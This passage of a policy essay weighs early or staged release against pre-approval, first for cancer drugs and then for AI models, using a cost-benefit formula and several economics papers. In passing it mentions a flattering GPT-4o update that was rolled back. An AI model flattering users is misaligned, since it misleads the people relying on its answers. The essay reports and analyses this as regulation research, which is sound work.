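| Tw | Years to an answer if the regulator waits | 3 |
| Tr | Years to an answer after early release | 3 |
| D | Years between the answer and removal | 0 |
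| K | Harm that removal cannot undo | 0 |

With these values, the expected benefit is 3,600 life years and the expected harm is 1,200, so early release gains 2,400. If a bad product stays on sale for nine years instead of three, the expected harm rises to 3,600 and the gain is zero. Even if the regulator acts at once, early release does more harm than good when K is above 6,000 life years, because K has a 40 percent chance of occurring (0.4 × 6,000 = 2,400).

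The study takes three years either way, so the whole gain of 2,400 life years comes from earlier access and none from learning. In this formula, release helps people learn only if Tr is shorter than Tw. Releasing a drug can instead lengthen Tr by making recruitment harder. If Tr rises to five years, the gain falls to 1,600 life years.

The median time on the market for withdrawn cancer indications was 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial began before approval and 7.3 years when it didn't. Using these figures for Tr + D gives a gain of 2,080 life years in the first case and 680 in the second. The other numbers are invented, but the comparison shows how much a late trial can reduce the gain.

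A regulator that is slow to withdraw products should also be stricter about approving them. If K is zero, early release breaks even when p/(1 − p) = H(Tr + D)/(B·Tw). In the example, the product needs a one-in-three chance of being good if removal is prompt, and a 60 percent chance if a bad product stays on the market for nine years. The number of users doesn't affect this threshold, because a larger market increases the expected benefit and harm in the same proportion.

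The formula assumes the study gets the right answer, although trials can miss real benefits and find false ones. It holds the number of users constant and ignores money. It also treats p as fixed, but if a regulator starts approving weaker candidates, companies will probably submit more of them. It has no term for lessons that carry over to the next product, which are a large part of what AI companies promise.

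### What early access gained for Medicare patients

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, by Naci and colleagues, estimates parts of this trade-off for 90 indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. An estimated 178,708 Medicare patients took drugs for these indications during the early-access period, which ended when FDA converted the accelerated approval to regular approval, when the indication was withdrawn, or at the end of 2020. By the end of 2022, these patients had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each, and Medicare had spent an extra $20.1 billion.

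The researchers first listed the indications and what had become of each. Medicare publishes how many people use a drug but not why, so they used a large private insurer's claims to estimate the share of patients who took each drug for the relevant disease. They took survival results from trials and drug spending from Medicare's records, and combined all the data in a model that follows each month's new patients.

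The model uses the median survival for each treatment to estimate a smooth survival curve. If half the patients on standard treatment die within 12 months and half of those on the new drug die within 16, the model estimates that 50 percent of patients on standard treatment and 59 percent of those on the new drug are alive at one year. It adds up these gaps month by month and multiplies the total by the number of patients.

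Some of its assumptions favour the drugs. It counts any survival difference from the trials, even one that could be due to chance. When a prescription could belong to several indications, it assigns the prescription to one with a survival gain. Other assumptions work against the drugs. It assigns no gain to indications without survival data, and it stops counting at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive.

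The study also leaves out quality of life and harm from side effects. Where a randomised trial measured overall survival, the result already includes deaths from side effects, but not nausea or weeks in hospital. The estimate is therefore good evidence of a net gain in length of life, but not a complete value for H.

Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The model estimated no gain for 41 of the 90 indications and a loss for four. Seventeen percent of patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and the share had risen to 26 percent by 2020.

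So B is an average over a few large successes and many drugs that added little or nothing. This is a good argument for early release, because a regulator can't reliably pick the three winners in advance and a stricter rule might have delayed one of them. It is an equally good argument for quickly settling whether the other drugs work.

In breast cancer, by contrast, indications with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, and those without one took 36. Tw was therefore short for the drugs with a survival benefit, and Tr + D was long for the others. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 life years, or about 19 days each, at an extra cost of $7.4 billion.

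Counting the money spent can change whether early release gains more than it costs. Medicare paid an average of $263,371 per life year gained, and US analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as the limit of good value. The cost per life year was about $26,000 for melanoma, but works out to roughly $900,000 for all cancers except melanoma and lung cancer. If Medicare could have bought life years elsewhere for $150,000 each, the same $20.1 billion would have bought 134,000, well above the 76,164 it got. This is an objection more to the price than to the timing, because prices 43 percent lower would have brought the average down to $150,000 without making anyone wait.

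The length of the wait is uncertain too. The study assumes that, without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the FDA actually converted the drug to regular approval. A company with nothing to sell might have finished its trial sooner. When the researchers capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial in their source, the cost fell to $178,728 per life year.

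Naci and colleagues also criticise the industry-sponsored estimate of 263,000 life years, which covers US patients generally, because it left out 47 percent of eligible indications and relied partly on non-randomised studies. But the industry's estimate per patient, about three and a half months, is the lower of the two. The two estimates are therefore fairly consistent in showing that early access lengthened lives on average, and neither shows that regulators learned anything sooner.

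### Learning when harm can't be undone

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the harder case, in which mistakes can't be fully reversed. They model an economy where each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't go back.

In the worked example, society initially sees a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent. The best plan is to begin where the damage would be smallest and add riskier sectors as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and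 almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they make the damage proportional to the technology's power, so B, H and K all grow together. A short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come, while the harm from being trapped keeps growing. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

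The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The economists got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they assumed damages of one to five times a sector's output. They also assumed that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so in their model society can learn by waiting.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its two-period model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

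Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Gains in the second period count for 0.9 as much as gains in the first. In the first period, full adoption loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. In the 60 percent of cases where it is safe, society keeps using it, which adds 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6). The expected total is +0.34, so a planner should adopt the AI despite the expected loss in the first period.

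If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should not adopt at all. With a 35 percent chance of harm, the best first step is to adopt in about 46 percent of uses. With a 30 percent chance, it is about 59 percent, although a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt everywhere. (These figures follow from the model's payoffs. Two formulas printed in the January 2024 version do not.)

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
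|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, mild pessimists speed up |
| Without use, as in a laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

The table compares each case with a society that can't learn at all. The question of whether a drug works belongs mostly in the bottom row. Gans also gives drugs as an example of successful testing before sale, but expects such testing to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once everyone uses it.

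The weak point in Gans's model is its assumption that the planner always discovers the harm at full adoption and stops at once, which makes D zero. If full adoption exposed a harmful AI only half the time, society would keep using half of the harmful ones, and the gain of 0.34 would become a loss of 0.02. The case for learning through use therefore depends on somebody looking for the harm and acting on it.

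In the model, the chance of discovering a harm is also proportional to adoption, so a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance. That assumption suits rare harms, but a common harm will show up in a much smaller group, which makes releasing in stages better than either extreme.

Take the first example, but with only a 30 percent chance that the product is good and no way to find out except through use. Releasing it to all 10,000 people for three years loses 300 life years on average. Releasing it to 1,000 of them loses only 30, and gives a 30 percent chance of learning that the other 9,000 should have it too, which would gain 1,800 life years every year. This is the best case for staged release, but it holds only if the question can't be answered without real use, the first group is large enough to answer it, and a bad answer stops the next stage.

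In both models, the planner wants to know the truth, but in practice the company usually pays for the research and profits from approval whatever the research shows. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines this conflict of interest. In this model, the company keeps testing until the evidence is good enough for approval or so poor that it gives up. The regulator doesn't pay for the tests, so it tends to ask for too many, and some companies then abandon products that more testing might have supported. The regulator does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard.

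In this model, a regulator that sets the standard in advance makes no mistakes if testing is free and delay does no harm. If testing is expensive or delay does enough harm, society can do better by leaving more of the decision to the company, because society then loses fewer good products. But the model treats approval as final, a problem that accelerated approval was meant to avoid by making early approval provisional.

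Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add learning after release and the power to withdraw a product. In their model, an unregulated company launches at once and never withdraws, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. If a good product would greatly benefit others, they favour lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, with no liability for harm. If that benefit would be small, they favour liability to discourage companies from pursuing too many doubtful products.

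This argument for leniency depends on evidence arriving by itself after release, at no direct cost. That is roughly true of doctors' reports of unusual new side effects, but not of survival trials.

Withdrawal can also be too expensive to be worth it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) works out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision on activities that reveal their effects only once they are under way and are costly to undo. Few drugs fit that description, since patients can usually stop taking them, though a one-time gene therapy comes closer.

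### What changes for AI

AI differs from drugs in ways that affect almost every term of the formula, and not all in the same direction.

| Difference | Terms affected | Effect on the case for early release |
|---|---|---|
| New models replace old ones within months | Tw, Tr | Waiting costs more, but slow answers arrive too late |
| The developer hosts the model and can switch it off | D, K | Stronger |
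| The developer publishes the model for download | D, K | Weaker |
| The developer can log use and randomise it | Tr | Stronger |
| Harm may fall on people who don't use the model | H, Tr | Weaker |
| Misusers may wait for full release | p, Tr | Weaker |

A three-year study before release makes sense for a drug that doctors may prescribe for decades. The same requirement would effectively ban an AI model, because better models would have replaced it by the time the study ended. Anthropic went from the restricted Mythos Preview to the public Fable 5 in about two months. But AI users can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it, and B will often be much smaller for them than for a cancer patient.

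Studies are also less useful when products are soon replaced. If a model is on sale for nine months and a study of its effects on users takes 18 months, the results describe a model the company no longer sells. They are still useful if later models share the feature that caused the harm. A study requirement should therefore apply to that feature, such as training on users' approval, and remain in force when the company changes the model's name or version. Otherwise, a company could avoid every long study by releasing a new model.

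How a company releases a model matters at least as much as when. OpenAI could roll back its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so D was close to zero. If a company publishes a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, D runs until people stop using their copies. If an answer takes three years and people go on using a harmful model for another six, the whole gain disappears, as in the nine-year case.

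A developer planning a staged release should treat sharing a model's weights as a step that may be impossible to reverse, however few people receive them. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and others it had vetted, and somebody leaked them a week later (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

Hosting doesn't remove K either. A developer can switch off a model that has helped someone steal data or design a weapon, but that won't recover the data or the design. A small chance of such harm can outweigh everything else. If the product in the example is 99 percent likely to be good, early release gains about 5,900 life years before K is counted. A 1 percent chance of irreversibly losing 591,000 life years, or about 15,000 deaths if each person loses 40 years of life, cancels that gain.

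AI developers can answer some questions much faster than drug companies, because they already log conversations and run A/B tests. Cutting Tr from three years to six months in the example raises the gain from 2,400 to 3,400. But fast data collection helps only with the questions developers choose to ask, and it doesn't shorten the wait to observe a harm that takes a year to develop.

Logs are also a poor guide to harm to people other than the user. A patient who takes a risky drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. When someone uses AI to write scam messages, the harm falls on strangers who don't appear in the developer's records, while the user gets the benefit. If a bad product harms other people as much as its users, H doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the gain in the example falls by half, to 1,200. The cause of the harm may also take longer to find.

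Acemoglu and Lensman show why companies can't be expected to correct this themselves. A company that counts only part of the damage will adopt a technology too early. It may also start with the wrong uses, since disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platform. They suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors can adopt freely and high-risk ones must wait. That amounts to staging by use instead of by number of users.

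The most awkward difference from drugs is that people who want to misuse a model can choose when to do it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Several thought that staged release would help developers detect problems early and give them time to respond. Others pointed out that misusers could wait for the full release, and that some risks appear only when many different people use a model.

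A first stage without visible misuse can then be falsely reassuring. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would produce visible misuse in the first stage 80 percent of the time. If none appears, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 12 percent. But if most misusers are waiting, and a dangerous model would produce visible misuse only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 38 percent. The developer sees no misuse in either case, but can get better evidence by paying skilled people to attack the model, who have no reason to wait.

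Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures as priorities, and staged release isn't among them. Several of the eight come before release, such as outside audits and checks on how a company tests for dangerous abilities. Another of the eight is a set of risk limits, chosen by a third party, that would immediately halt development or release if crossed. This would give staged AI releases the stopping rule that most have lacked. Between 51 and 78 percent of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such limits would work.

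The survey measures opinion. Only a quarter of the experts invited took part, and 8 percent of the respondents were from industry. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. The drug record suggests that these conditions are hard to meet.

### An FDA for AI

There is an active debate over whether governments should approve AI models as they approve drugs. Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?* raises the question. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites them, calls for serious consideration of approval rules for frontier models, the most advanced ones. It acknowledges the difficulties and doesn't recommend starting immediately. It lists three urgent preparations and four others that governments should seriously pursue before applying approval rules to these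 models.

One good argument for approval is that it can give companies a reason to look for harm before launch. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can look for harm before launch only by using resources it needs to make the product succeed. The regulator in the model can act only after launch. If it then uses fines, bans and investigations efficiently, the company has no reason to look early.

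When this regulator expects modest harm, it leaves unexamined products on sale, so evidence of harm can only lead to a fine for the company. When it expects large harm, it bans unexamined products, but it also sets fines for known harm so high that the company earns nothing by coming forward. To make early research worthwhile, the regulator has to accept some inefficiency, for example by banning unexamined products even when it expects only modest harm.

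An approval rule works in a similar way, because a company that brings no evidence can't sell. The rule would probably make AI developers look harder before release, though Figueroa and colleagues' model fits them imperfectly. It is mainly about products that are difficult to change after launch, whereas the developer of a hosted AI system can often repair a fault and keep selling. In the model, competition for a whole market also makes each company look less, although several companies together may find more than one would.

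Approval could also help honest developers. Gans cites Agrawal and colleagues, who argue that an FDA-like check would assure businesses that an AI system is safe to adopt. Buyers can't easily test a model themselves, so a trusted check could speed up adoption.

The main difficulty is deciding what to approve, because a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's indication. People use the same model to write code, ask about symptoms and talk about their marriages, and no single trial could show that it is good for all of these. Developers also change models after release, so officials would need a rule for which changes require a new approval. A rule that exempted small updates might have allowed the flattering version of GPT-4o to be released without one.

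Approval is much easier when the use is narrow. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices containing AI by May 2024. An AI system that looks for tumours on scans has a defined task, a known group of patients and a measurable error rate. The FDA's experience with such devices is a good precedent for approving particular uses of AI, but a weaker one for approving a general model.

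Testing before approval would also miss effects that appear only after people have changed their habits. No developer could supply evidence about those effects before any release, so approval would have to be provisional, with a required study afterwards. The regulator would then be tempted, as FDA has been, to tolerate delays in that study.

Henry and Ottaviani warn about regulators that demand too much evidence. This is less of a concern for AI in one respect, because many AI tests take days and cost little compared with a clinical trial, so a high standard need not drive developers away. Review time is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A three-month review takes up a third of the life of a model that will be replaced after nine months, but only a small part of the life of most drugs.

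Under the formula, approval before release is most valuable where D or K could be very large, as with publishing the weights of a model that might help people build weapons. If publishing them proves to be a mistake, no later study can repair it. For a hosted model whose likely faults are visible and reversible, early release to a limited group, with a fixed question and a result that would stop expansion, will often be better than a long review. The hard cases are hosted models that could do irreversible harm through a single user. Switching such a model off afterward would help little, so most of the evidence has to come from tests before release.
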